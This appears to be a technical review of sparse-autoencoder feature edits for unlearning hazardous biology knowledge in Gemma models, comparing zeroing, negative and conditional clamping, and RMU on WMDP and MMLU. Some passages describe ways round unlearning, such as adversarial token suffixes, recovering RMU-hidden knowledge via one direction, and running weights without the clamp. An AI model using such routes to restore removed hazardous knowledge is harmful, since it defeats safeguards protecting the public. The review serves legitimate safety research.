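# Zeroing, negative clamping and conditional clamping of sparse-autoencoder features at one layer and at several

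## What each intervention does to the model's activations

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a sum of a few features, many of which match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in code. Individual terms can be removed from this sum, so the method appeals to people who want to remove something from a model, such as detailed knowledge about pathogens, without retraining it. They find the features that carry the topic and change their values while the model runs.

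The simplest edit sets a feature to zero. Researchers also force features to negative values, either on every token or only where some condition is met, and they make these edits at one layer or at several. Papers loosely call nearly all of these edits "clamping", "ablation" or "steering", but a little algebra shows that they differ greatly in how much they change the model's activations.

### The residual stream and the autoencoder

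A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running vector for each token through its layers. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

new x = x + (the layer's output, computed from x)

Each layer adds to the residual stream vector without overwriting it, so whatever layer 7 adds is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Course notes by Bau Lab trace this idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them. Changing the vector at one layer therefore changes the input of every later layer and, through attention, the processing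 of later tokens.

Write x for the vector of one token at one layer. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe the autoencoder as two steps. An encoder turns x into a long list of feature values z, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = b′ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The number of features, M, is much larger than the length of x. The autoencoder learns the weights W, b and b′. Feature i adds zᵢdᵢ to x̂, where zᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Training pushes x̂ towards x and penalises codes with many or large non-zero values, so most features are exactly zero on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features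 were active on a token. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 2B. About 59 of those features are active at a time, so the average feature is zero on about 99.6% of tokens.

The function σ determines whether a feature fires. Older designs use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the encoder's raw score for a feature can be low but still positive when the concept is absent, and the ReLU lets these false positives through. Their JumpReLU gives each feature its own positive threshold θ, turning scores below θ into zero and leaving scores above it unchanged. With θ = 1, a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0 and a raw score of 1.2 stays 1.2, whereas a ReLU would keep both.

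The reconstructions x̂ from Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations x, which leaves up to 35% in the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. Farrell and colleagues discarded this error by replacing the activation with its reconstruction, without editing any features. This raised next-token prediction loss by 0.86 in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.89 in the chat version, which more than doubles the model's perplexity.

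### One formula for every edit

Templeton and colleagues avoid this cost by leaving the error where it is. They split x into reconstruction and error, change one feature's value inside the reconstruction, add the old error back, and let the remaining layers run on the result. Suppose the feature has the value z and the direction d, and its new value is to be c. The activation contained z·d and now contains c·d, with everything else as before. So

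x′ = x + (c − z)d

The bias, the other features and the error all cancel, so the autoencoder only computes z and supplies d. Where c equals z, the model runs exactly as it would without the autoencoder. For several features at one layer, the terms add as vectors, so two pushes of length 20 combine to a length of 40 if their directions coincide and about 28 if they are perpendicular. Across layers, the formula holds at each layer in turn, but an edit at one layer changes the z that the encoder computes at the next.

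An edit that discards the error gives x′ = x − e + (c − z)d, so it disturbs the model even where c = z. Some researchers discard the error on purpose. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares the reconstruction without one feature to the full reconstruction, to measure how the model's output changes when that feature is removed. Both reconstructions omit the error, so the comparison isolates the feature's effect well, but it does not measure how far the edited model has drifted from the original. Side-effect figures from edits that discard the error therefore should not be compared directly with figures from edits that keep it.

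All the rules are choices of c:

- Zero ablation takes c = 0, and the activation changes by −z·d.
- Unconditional negative clamping takes a fixed negative c, for example −20, on every token.
- Conditional clamping takes a fixed c only where a gate is open. With g = 1 for an open gate and g = 0 for a closed one, x′ = x + g(c − z)d.
- Rescaling takes c = r·z, so that x′ = x + (r − 1)z·d. The coefficient r = 1 leaves the feature alone, r = 0 zeroes it, and a negative r reverses it.

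Suppose the decoder direction has length 1, the clamp value is −20, and the conditional clamp applies only when the feature fires. On a token where the feature's value z is 4, zeroing moves the activation by 4 and either clamp moves it by 24. On a token where the feature doesn't fire, the unconditional clamp moves the activation by 20, while zeroing and the conditional clamp leave it unchanged. The table adds two more tokens and a rescaling by r = −5, which matches both clamps at z = 4.

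| Feature value z | Zeroing | Unconditional clamp, c = −20 | Conditional clamp, c = −20 | Rescaling, r = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Zeroing a feature on every token has the same effect as zeroing it only where it fires, because where z = 0 there is nothing to subtract. The same is true of rescaling for every r. Conditional and unconditional clamping therefore differ only when the clamp value is not zero. An outside gate, such as one that limits the edit to prompts about biology, can reduce the number of tokens that zeroing changes, but no gate can make zeroing change a token where the feature is inactive.

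Farrell and colleagues report that zeroing a feature fails where clamping it to a negative value works. Their clamp acts only where the feature fires, so both edits affect the same tokens, and the difference in results must come from the size of the edit. Comparing zeroing with an unconditional clamp would vary both the size of the edit and the set of tokens that receive it.

The total change to the activations can depend mostly on how many tokens an intervention affects. Suppose a feature fires on 4 tokens in a text of 1,000, about the average rate in the autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, each time with the value 4. Summed over the text, zeroing moves the activations by 16 and a conditional clamp to −20 moves them by 96. An unconditional clamp to −20 moves them by 20,016, nearly all of it on tokens where the feature did not fire. These totals don't measure damage to the model, since later layers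 may make little use of the feature's direction on most of those tokens. The unconditional clamp relies on this to avoid damage much more than the conditional clamp does.

As the row for z = 0.5 shows, the conditional clamp goes from no push to nearly the full push as soon as the feature fires at all. This is a problem because weak firings are the least likely to match the feature's label. Templeton and colleagues found that their features became less specific as activation weakened, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature appeared to respond faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. With c = −20, the clamp would push the activations almost as hard for a faint response to another landmark as for a direct mention of the bridge. Rescaling makes only a small change when the feature fires weakly but a large one when it fires strongly, moving a token with z = 10 by 60.

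### Gates

A token gate depends on one token at a time. In Farrell and colleagues' method, each selected feature has its own gate, which opens when that feature's value is above zero. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) raise the threshold slightly above zero to exclude the weakest activations. They also try a gate that opens if any selected feature passes the threshold, and then clamps a different feature associated with refusals. That feature may well be inactive when the gate opens, in which case clamping changes its value by the full |c|, while zeroing it would have changed nothing.

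The 2024 method was also conditional, although the word "conditional" in the 2025 title suggests otherwise. Templeton and colleagues clamp features unconditionally, on every input and at every token position. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes another unconditional clamp, with the opposite sign. It keeps refusal features active throughout by holding them at high positive values, so that the model declines unsafe requests more often.

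A sequence gate depends on the whole input, or on the input plus what the model has written so far. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that tracks how often each feature has fired, its highest value, and its highest value within the first 64 tokens of the response. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a score, and the gate opens when the score reaches a threshold set on harmless examples to meet a target false-alarm rate. The system then replaces the answer with "I don't know" rather than clamping any features.

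They also prove two bounds. The average leak of forbidden knowledge is at most the detector's miss rate times the worst possible leak, and the average damage on harmless inputs is at most the detector's false-alarm rate times the worst possible damage. The damage bound carries over to a clamp behind the same gate, because it requires only that a closed gate leave the model unchanged. The leakage bound does not, because it assumes that the intervention never leaks once applied, which is reasonable for a canned refusal but unproven for any clamp.

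Even with a low error rate per token, token gates can often open by mistake somewhere in a long text. If a gate opens by mistake on one token in a thousand, independently each time, only about 37% of harmless 1,000-token passages go unedited. Real firings cluster, which raises that share, but attention carries the effect of a mistaken clamp to later tokens, including those whose own gates stay shut.

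### Values the encoder never outputs

ReLU and JumpReLU encoders cannot output negative numbers, so clamping a feature to a negative value such as −20 puts the autoencoder's code into a state that no text can produce. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but use negative clamps anyway, since the decoder can multiply a feature's direction by any number. Zeroing, by contrast, sets a feature to the value it already has on most tokens, although zero may be unusual in combination with the other active features.

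A clamp at −20 therefore has no natural interpretation in terms of the concept, because zero already means that the bridge is absent. The effect of such a vector on later layers has to be tested, and sometimes the result looks sensible. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for errors in code to −5 times its maximum while the model read a faulty program, and the model predicted the output that the program would have given without the fault. Clamps at around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They usually used values from −10 to 10 times the maximum, and they note that interesting effects typically required values outside the observed range. A strong positive clamp sets the feature to a value it never reached without intervention, and a negative clamp does so at any strength.

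The claim applies to the code and not necessarily to the activation. The encoder turns every negative score into zero, so it outputs 0 both for a vector that points away from a feature and for one that lacks it. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examined steering vectors, which researchers make by subtracting a model's activations on contrasting prompts. It consistently found about 50 features along which such a vector has a meaningful negative component that the autoencoder cannot represent. This suggests that the negative side of a feature direction can carry information. It does not prove that a model's activations ever reach the region where a clamp at −20 puts them, because a steering vector is a difference between activations and not itself an activation. A more direct test would project ordinary activations onto d and see how far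 below zero they reach. Running the encoder again after the edit would not help, since it would normally output 0 for a feature at −20, just as it does after zeroing.

The Strength of a clamp to −20 varies between autoencoders and between features. A decoder direction of length 2 doubles the change to the model's activations compared with one of length 1, and only some autoencoders are trained to keep these lengths at 1. Features also differ in range. One biology feature that Farrell and colleagues studied peaks at 10.88 on hazardous-biology text and at 2.6 on ordinary web text, so −20 is nearly twice the first maximum in magnitude and almost eight times the second. Templeton and colleagues partly avoid this problem by stating clamp values as multiples of a feature's maximum.

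### Measuring what was removed and what broke

Researchers usually test removal with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Its biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 questions. To pick features, researchers use the benchmark's forget sets, which contain the hazardous knowledge, and its retain sets, which contain safe text from the same fields. Each question has four options, so a model that knows none of the answers scores about 25% by guessing, and successful removal lowers accuracy to that level.

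Papers measure WMDP accuracy differently. Khoriaty and colleagues report the share of correct answers, which is 58.6% for their unedited model. Farrell and colleagues keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, to exclude lucky guesses. An older Gemma model, gemma-2b-it, answers 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly but only 172 of them under every ordering. The unedited model scores 100% by definition on Farrell and colleagues' measure, so a drop "to 50%" means different things in the two papers.

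The strict filter keeps some questions that the model can answer from the options alone. When Farrell and colleagues deleted the question and showed the model only the answers, it still chose the right option under every ordering on 39 of those 172 questions. In WMDP-bio, the longest option is correct 42% of the time. Some of what an edit removes may therefore be test-taking skill.

That is one reason to run a second multiple-choice exam on harmless subjects, since an edit that only breaks the model's ability to pick a letter will lower that score too. The standard choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad test of academic knowledge. Both groups use a small part of it, covering high-school history and geography, college computer science and human aging. Khoriaty and colleagues use 725 questions. After filtering, Farrell and colleagues have 300 for Gemma 2 2B and 97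 for the older model, so one question shifts the older model's score by about one percentage point.

Exam scores are a poor measure of whether the model can still write, so researchers compute the loss added, which is the edited model's average next-token prediction loss on ordinary text minus the original model's. Farrell and colleagues use 50,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises perplexity by about 11%, and adding 0.89 multiplies it by 2.4.

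Averages of this kind understate the damage that conditional edits do where they apply. Suppose a gate opens on one web token in a thousand and the clamp raises the loss there by 3, enough to ruin the model's predictions on those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.003, provided the effect doesn't spill over to neighbouring tokens. A low average may therefore mean that the edit is mild, or only that it rarely applies to web text. A user who asks about ordinary biology will trigger it far more often than web text does.

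To measure judged fluency, a human reader, or more often another language model, grades the edited model's own output for grammar and coherence on a fixed scale. This catches endless repetition of a word, which perplexity computed on the same output can miss because the repetition is very easy to predict. The grades depend on the judge and its instructions, so they are much more comparable within a study than between studies.

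## Zeroing against negative clamping at one layer: the 2024 biology experiment

The claim that zeroing fails where a negative clamp works comes from a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper by Farrell and colleagues. *SAEBench* (2025), now a standard benchmark for comparing sparse autoencoders, adopted their negative clamp for its unlearning test. The experiment is small, and only one part of it supports the case against zeroing.

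Farrell and colleagues used two of Google's small chat models, gemma-2b-it and its successor gemma-2-2b-it. For the older model, they trained their own autoencoder at layer 9 of 18, with about 16,000 features, about 20 of which fire on a typical token. They chose the layer by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find where doing so changes the answer. For the newer model, they used a layer-3 autoencoder from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection. Every edit in the paper is at a single layer.

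The experiment uses only the WMDP-bio questions that a model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For the older model, 172 questions qualify. For the newer model, the paper gives "1522/1273", an obvious misprint, so the number of questions behind that model's percentages is uncertain.

The clamp already acts only on tokens where the feature fires. Multiplying the feature's value by a negative constant instead removed about as much knowledge but did more damage elsewhere, especially with several features at once.

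### One feature and one question

Feature 9163 of the older model's autoencoder fires on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Question 841 is about why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The feature fires mainly on the words of the correct answer, A, which is that human activity exerts selective pressure.

Farrell and colleagues clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200 and recorded the probability of each letter. With the feature zeroed, the model still gave A more than 99%, and very little changed down to −5. Between −10 and −15, A began to lose probability to C, and at about −18 to −20 C passed 99%. Clamps in this range added very little loss on web text. The added loss grew by several orders of magnitude at stronger clamps but stayed low in absolute terms. Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions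 did not drop at any clamp down to −30.

When the probability of A is this close to 1, it can stay almost unchanged while the log-odds of A against C (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) fall considerably. For A to go from above 99% to below 1% while C does the reverse, the log-odds must fall by at least 9.2. If the model started at 99.99% for A, a fall of 3 would still leave it at about 99.8%, and the curve would look flat. So zeroing may have lowered the log-odds without visibly changing the probability. However, Farrell and colleagues report that the logit of A, the raw score behind its probability, also began to fall only between −10 and −15.

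The edited model puts more than 99% of its probability on a wrong option, whereas a model that had lost its information about bats should spread its probability over all four. The feature fires mainly on the text of option A, the right answer, so the clamp disturbs that option much more than the other three. The model may choose C because the clamp has corrupted its representation of option A, regardless of what information it has about antibiotic resistance.

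As a control, Farrell and colleagues clamped other features, chosen at random among those that fire on the same prompt. Some had no effect, and some changed the answer but had large side effects. Only the biology features changed the answer without large side effects. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have had the same effect, but the other features probably fired on different words from the biology features, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of disturbing option A.

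Reordering the answer options tests the same edit more strictly. The clamped model got question 841 wrong in 19 of the 24 orders and right in 5. A model that always picks A would get 6 right without any knowledge, and Farrell and colleagues set that as the most a perfectly unlearned model can get right. Across other features and questions, the number of orders unlearned ranged from 2 to 24. At the low end, the edit has mostly changed how the model handles a particular arrangement of options. Testing only one fixed order would count some of those cases as successes.

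### Ten, twenty and fifty features

Farrell and colleagues edited many features together at layer 3 of the newer model. To choose them, they counted how often each feature fires on the WMDP biology corpus and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded any feature that fires on more than 1% of WikiText tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fire on the biology corpus, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. The clamp values were −1, −10, −50 and −100.

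Sets of ten features gave the best trade-off between biology accuracy and added loss on web text. The selection rule may explain why larger sets add more loss. It allows each feature to fire on up to 1% of ordinary tokens, so ten features can disturb at most 10% of those tokens and fifty can disturb up to half. On MMLU, no set size was clearly best.

They compared these runs with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method from the team that built the WMDP benchmark. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists it among the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU changes the model's weights at three layers, so that hazardous text produces useless activations at a chosen layer while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Its training loss, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives it, has two parts:

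loss = average over forget text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the activation of the model in training, h₀ is that of the original model, and u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed during training. The number c sets how far along u training tries to move the activations of hazardous text, and α sets how strongly training protects ordinary text. The forget term is smallest when every token of hazardous text has the same activation, c·u. Farrell and colleagues tried values of c from 100 to 400 and of α from 100 to 500, at layers 3, 7 and 11.

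Clamping and RMU could both reduce biology accuracy to similar levels. At those levels, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that clamping has side effects similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either the autoencoders or the intervention method would have to change a great deal for clamping to compete.

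The two side-effect measures give conflicting results, probably because they sample different text. The clamps do nothing on a web page where none of the chosen features fire, while RMU's altered weights process every token. MMLU questions share their format and some of their academic vocabulary with the biology questions. The selection rule compares biology text with Wikipedia and includes no exam questions, so a feature for exam-like phrasing could pass it. Someone who mostly asks the model test questions would see the larger side effects, and someone who uses it to continue web text would see the smaller ones.

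RMU's scores also need caution. On the older model, it cut biology accuracy sharply with little added loss and no harm to MMLU, but the resulting model answered "A" on 62% of questions, against 25% for the original. Some of its apparent ignorance therefore comes from favoring one letter. Farrell and colleagues also cite Arditi and Chughtai (2024), who recovered much of the lost knowledge from an RMU model by removing a single direction from its activations. Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU partly works by detecting hazardous prompts and then adding a large vector that outweighs the rest of the residual stream.

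### Swapping in random directions

Clamping could work the way Arditi and Chughtai describe RMU working, with the encoder detecting biology and the clamp adding a large vector that disrupts the model. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original biology features as triggers, but whenever one fired, they clamped a randomly selected feature to a large negative value instead. The random clamp should fail if clamping works by removing biology from the activation, but should do about as well as the original if any large push at the right moment is enough.

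On the newer model, the random directions removed substantially less biology knowledge than the top ten features at layer 3, and added more loss. On the older model, at layer 9, the random directions removed as much as the real features.

The result on the older model fits poorly with the idea that clamping removes knowledge. As Farrell and colleagues describe the test, the biology features only serve as triggers, so their contribution should still be in the activation. If so, the model stopped answering correctly even though the features that supposedly carry the knowledge were intact.

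The contrast can't be attributed to the models alone, because the runs also differ in layer, autoencoder and how the features were chosen. For the older model, Farrell and colleagues selected features by attribution. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the right answer, clamped the top 20 features for each question to −20 one at a time, and kept those that changed the answer without harming performance on the MMLU questions. This procedure favours features that fire on the words a particular answer depends on, and a random push on those words may be just as harmful. Features chosen by how often they fire on biology text may not fire on those words, so the direction of the push could matter more for them. Running both selection methods on both models would separate these explanations.

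The newer model's results are evidence that the decoder direction matters, but the clamp may still work by disrupting the model. Later layers respond to some directions much more than others, so a strong push along a direction they use for biology may ruin biology answers without erasing anything. Farrell and colleagues note that the knowledge stays in the weights, since the clamp only changes activations. A reliably wrong answer may be good enough for a company that serves a model through an interface and applies the clamp itself, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without the clamp.

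### Does zeroing work at one layer?

The abstract describes zeroing as ineffective, and the conclusion cites the sweep on feature 9163 in support, but that sweep tested only one feature on one question. In the runs with 10, 20 and 50 features, the clamp value closest to zero was −1, so they don't show the effect of zeroing a whole set of biology features.

Hoang and colleagues zeroed whole sets of features at layer 12 of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and added the reconstruction error back. They used four tasks that the model must solve from its prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier random sequence, giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain trigger words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word after some examples. For each task, they selected features that fire on at least 90% of examples and zeroed them together at the last token of the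 prompt. They repeated this with three kinds of autoencoder: ReLU, TopK, which keeps only the highest-scoring features on each token, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes.

The unedited model scores 100% by construction. The table first gives the model's accuracy after zeroing the chosen features. The figure in brackets is its average accuracy after zeroing random sets of the same size, whose features fire about as often and as strongly. The last figure is the number of features zeroed.

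| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3), 5 | 65.1 (95.7), 5 | 64.3 (95.8), 4 |
| Labelling | 76.5 (93.4), 25 | 18.4 (93.6), 9 | 19.9 (94.7), 14 |
| Invented rules | 71.3 (94.4), 78 | 47.1 (95.7), 22 | 17.9 (92.1), 20 |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7), 27 | 72.9 (98.2), 14 | 66.0 (97.5), 16 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 4.3 to 82.1 points, and always by more than with the random sets. Zeroing can therefore disable a behaviour at one layer, but the effect depends heavily on the autoencoder. On the invented rules, zeroing 78 ReLU features lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while zeroing 20 Matryoshka features lowered it by 82.1. The ReLU results are the weakest on every task. Farrell and colleagues trained the autoencoder that contains feature 9163 with techniques similar to those of Templeton and colleagues, who used a ReLU.

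Zeroing a single feature can also affect the output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose decoder direction points towards a coherent group of output words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They zeroed each feature on the token where it fires most strongly and measured the change in the logit of the word it should promote most. Across 16 layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1. Zeroing other features with decoder directions of similar length, on the same token, changed that logit by only 0.02 to 0.13. A logit change of 0.8 changes the odds of the word by a factor of about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of more than a thousand. The largest effects came in the last layers, where little computation remains before the output.

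This is close to the best case for zeroing, since Liu and Deng chose the feature, the token and the output word to match. Typical effects are far smaller. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeroing a single feature from a selected top 50 in Gemma 2 2B had an average effect of 0.016 nats per prediction, the unit this report uses for loss. In GPT-2 the average was 0.097, but it fell to 0.013 when the selection excluded features aligned with the dominant direction of the activations. A null result for one feature on one question is therefore unsurprising, and is weak evidence about zeroing as a method.

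Choosing features by when they fire makes such null results more likely. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first for this kind of question barely changed that probability. Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern holds across four pairs of models and autoencoders. When zeroing had a nonzero effect, predictions from gradients got its direction right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe fitted to activations.

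Farrell and colleagues' layer 3 rule, which counts how often features fire, is also based on activations. Their attribution method is much closer to what Guo and colleagues recommend. It multiplies a feature's value z by g, the slope of the answer's score along the decoder direction. The product z·g is a first-order estimate of how much zeroing the feature would lower that score. For a clamp to −20, the estimate is (z + 20)·g, so clamping a feature with the value 4 should have six times the effect of zeroing it. Clamping a feature can therefore change the answer when zeroing it barely affects the score, even if both edits act through the same mechanism.

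Guo and colleagues found that that estimate predicted the direction of the effect well when they moved a feature by its maximum observed value, but failed for most features at five times that distance. Feature 9163 has a maximum of 10.88, so clamping it to −20 moves it by roughly two to three times its maximum, and clamping it to −100 would move it by at least nine times its maximum.

Redundancy could produce the sharper threshold in the sweep. Autoencoders often spread one concept over several features with similar decoder directions. Suppose four biology features, each with a decoder direction of length 1, fire on a token with the value 4. One is edited, and the other three each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with it. Together the four contribute 4 + 3 × 2.8 = 12.4 along the edited feature's direction. Zeroing that feature leaves 8.4, which is most of the signal. Clamping it to −8.4 cancels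 the signal along that direction exactly, and clamping it to −20 reverses the signal to −11.6. If this explanation is right, the negative value compensates for the three unedited features, and zeroing all four would remove the concept without producing an unusual activation.

However, a clamp can only compensate for neighbouring features that fire on the same token as the edited feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that 21.5% of feature pairs with similar decoder directions fire at largely separate positions. Where a neighbour fires without the edited feature, the clamp is not applied, so it misses that part of the concept just as zeroing does.

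Other parts of the network may also compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that seem unimportant until someone removes the main circuit for a task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not repair. They studied individual neurons and directions in the weights, rather than autoencoder features, in four models judging whether statements are true. One or two neurons accounted for more than half of each verdict. Of 81 directions in later layers, 52 opposed those neurons in proportion to their signal, even in the unedited model. Weakening the neurons also weakened this opposition, which can look like other components compensating.

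Such compensation by later layers would make zeroing look weaker than it is, but it doesn't explain why zeroing fails where clamping succeeds. If later layers cancel 40% of a feature's contribution, both edits lose 40% of their effect, and the clamp's effect is still six times as large as zeroing's.

Ahmad and colleagues use a more helpful scale, on which +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a feature has the value 4 on one prompt and 0 on its match, zeroing it moves it to −1 on this scale, which already removes the feature's whole difference between the two prompts. Clamping it to −20 moves it to −11. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only between +1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that, and they tested no further than −7. If zeroing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, the model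 probably doesn't need that feature to give the answer, and a change of answer after clamping it to −20 is weak evidence that the feature held the knowledge.

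## Clamping only when a trigger fires: two designs from 2025

Farrell and colleagues' clamp lowered unrelated exam scores more than RMU did at the same level of forgetting. In spring 2025, two groups tried to reduce that harm by applying the negative clamp only when a trigger fires, still at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Both report results that match or beat RMU's, but the evidence that the trigger caused these results is much stronger for one design than for the other.

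### Clamp Prime and Refusal Clamp

Khoriaty and colleagues edited the base version of Gemma 2 2B at layer 7, using a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 features. They preferred the base version because more of its features have labels on Neuronpedia, a public site of feature descriptions. To select features, they counted how often each one fires on WMDP's hazardous-biology and safe-biology corpora. They discarded features that fire too often on the safe corpus (for example, on more than one token in 10,000) and ranked the rest by how often they fire on the hazardous one. Farrell and colleagues had allowed features to fire on up to one token in 100 on Wikipedia. Khoriaty and colleagues' filter is far stricter and uses text from the same field as the hazardous corpus, so a feature for biology in general should fail it.

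Clamp Prime uses a slightly raised firing threshold, and its best run clamped five features to −300. Refusal Clamp applies a negative clamp to one other feature, labeled as relating to refusals, when any selected feature exceeds the threshold. Its best run monitored ten features with a threshold of 0.05 and a clamp value of −500.

| | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Score as printed | Score recomputed |
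|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.60% | 57.10% | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% | 0.8065 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% | 0.7964 | 0.804 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% | 0.8226 | 0.831 |

The score, which they call alignment, combines forgetting and retention. For each exam, they compute how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives the edit:

R = (edited accuracy − 0.25) / (original accuracy − 0.25), with a maximum of 1

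alignment = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP-bio)

For Refusal Clamp, R is 0.0218/0.3360 = 0.065 on WMDP-bio and 0.2852/0.3210 = 0.888 on MMLU, so the score is 0.888 × 0.935 = 0.831, but the printed score is 0.8226. Both clamps' printed scores fit an original MMLU accuracy of about 57.4%, not the 57.1% in the same table. Recalculating with 57.1% leaves the ranking unchanged but shrinks Clamp Prime's deficit against RMU from 0.010 to 0.002.

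These gaps are small for the number of questions. On MMLU, the model gets about 14 fewer of 725 questions right with Clamp Prime and 26 fewer with Refusal Clamp. On WMDP-bio, sampling error alone makes each score uncertain by roughly 0.04, which is more than Refusal Clamp's 0.024 lead over RMU. The table also lists each method's best run, chosen by its score on these same questions, which favours whichever method had more settings to choose from.

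The raised threshold probably had no effect. Gemma Scope autoencoders use the JumpReLU, so a feature's value is either exactly zero or above its own threshold θ. For any feature with θ above 0.05, clamping when the value exceeds 0.05 therefore affects exactly the same tokens as clamping when it exceeds zero. The settings file that Khoriaty and colleagues print for their best Clamp Prime model also lists the ordinary clamp, which compares the feature with zero. Their software has a separate action for a raised threshold. If the file is right, that run used Farrell and colleagues' rule on different features, at a different layer and with a stronger clamp, so any improvement on the 2024 result would come from those changes.

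Their reason for raising the threshold is also confusing. They write that features are rarely exactly zero, and that at most 19% of them ever reach zero in the whole dataset, but in the same passage they write that features are rarely non-zero. Only the second statement fits an autoencoder in which a few dozen of 16,000 features fire at a time. The MMLU result also supports it. If those five features were above zero on most tokens, a gate at zero would push most tokens by at least 300, and the model would probably lose far more than 14 answers.

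Refusal Clamp has the best score, but its design is the least explained. It pushes a refusal feature to −500, which should, if anything, make the model less inclined to refuse. Khoriaty and colleagues say they clamp only one feature to reduce the number of clamps, but they do not explain why they push it down. Their small adversarial test hints at what the edit does. They searched for a string of extra tokens that would force the model to give the answer to one WMDP question about viral enzymes. Under this attack, the unedited model wrote about *E. coli* and viral RNA, while the Refusal Clamp and RMU models both kept producing gibberish.

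So on that question the edited model breaks down rather than refusing. This resembles Farrell and colleagues' swap test, in which biology features served only as triggers for a push in an unrelated direction. Pushing the refusal feature upwards, or setting a random feature to −500 behind the same gate, would show whether refusal has anything to do with the result.

The triggers are also a poor match for "hazardous knowledge". Clamp Prime's five features have labels about the coronavirus pandemic, viral RNA, viral infections, epidemiology and respiratory illness. Refusal Clamp adds features about mental health during the pandemic and safety rules for public spaces, among others. A question about COVID symptoms could easily trigger either clamp, and an exam on history, geography, ageing and computer science would reveal little of the damage.

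### Dynamic SAE Guardrails

A token gate ignores context, so it opens even if a virus feature fires only once in a history essay. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) present Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which assesses the whole input before clamping any features. It uses the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and a 16,000-feature autoencoder at layer 3.

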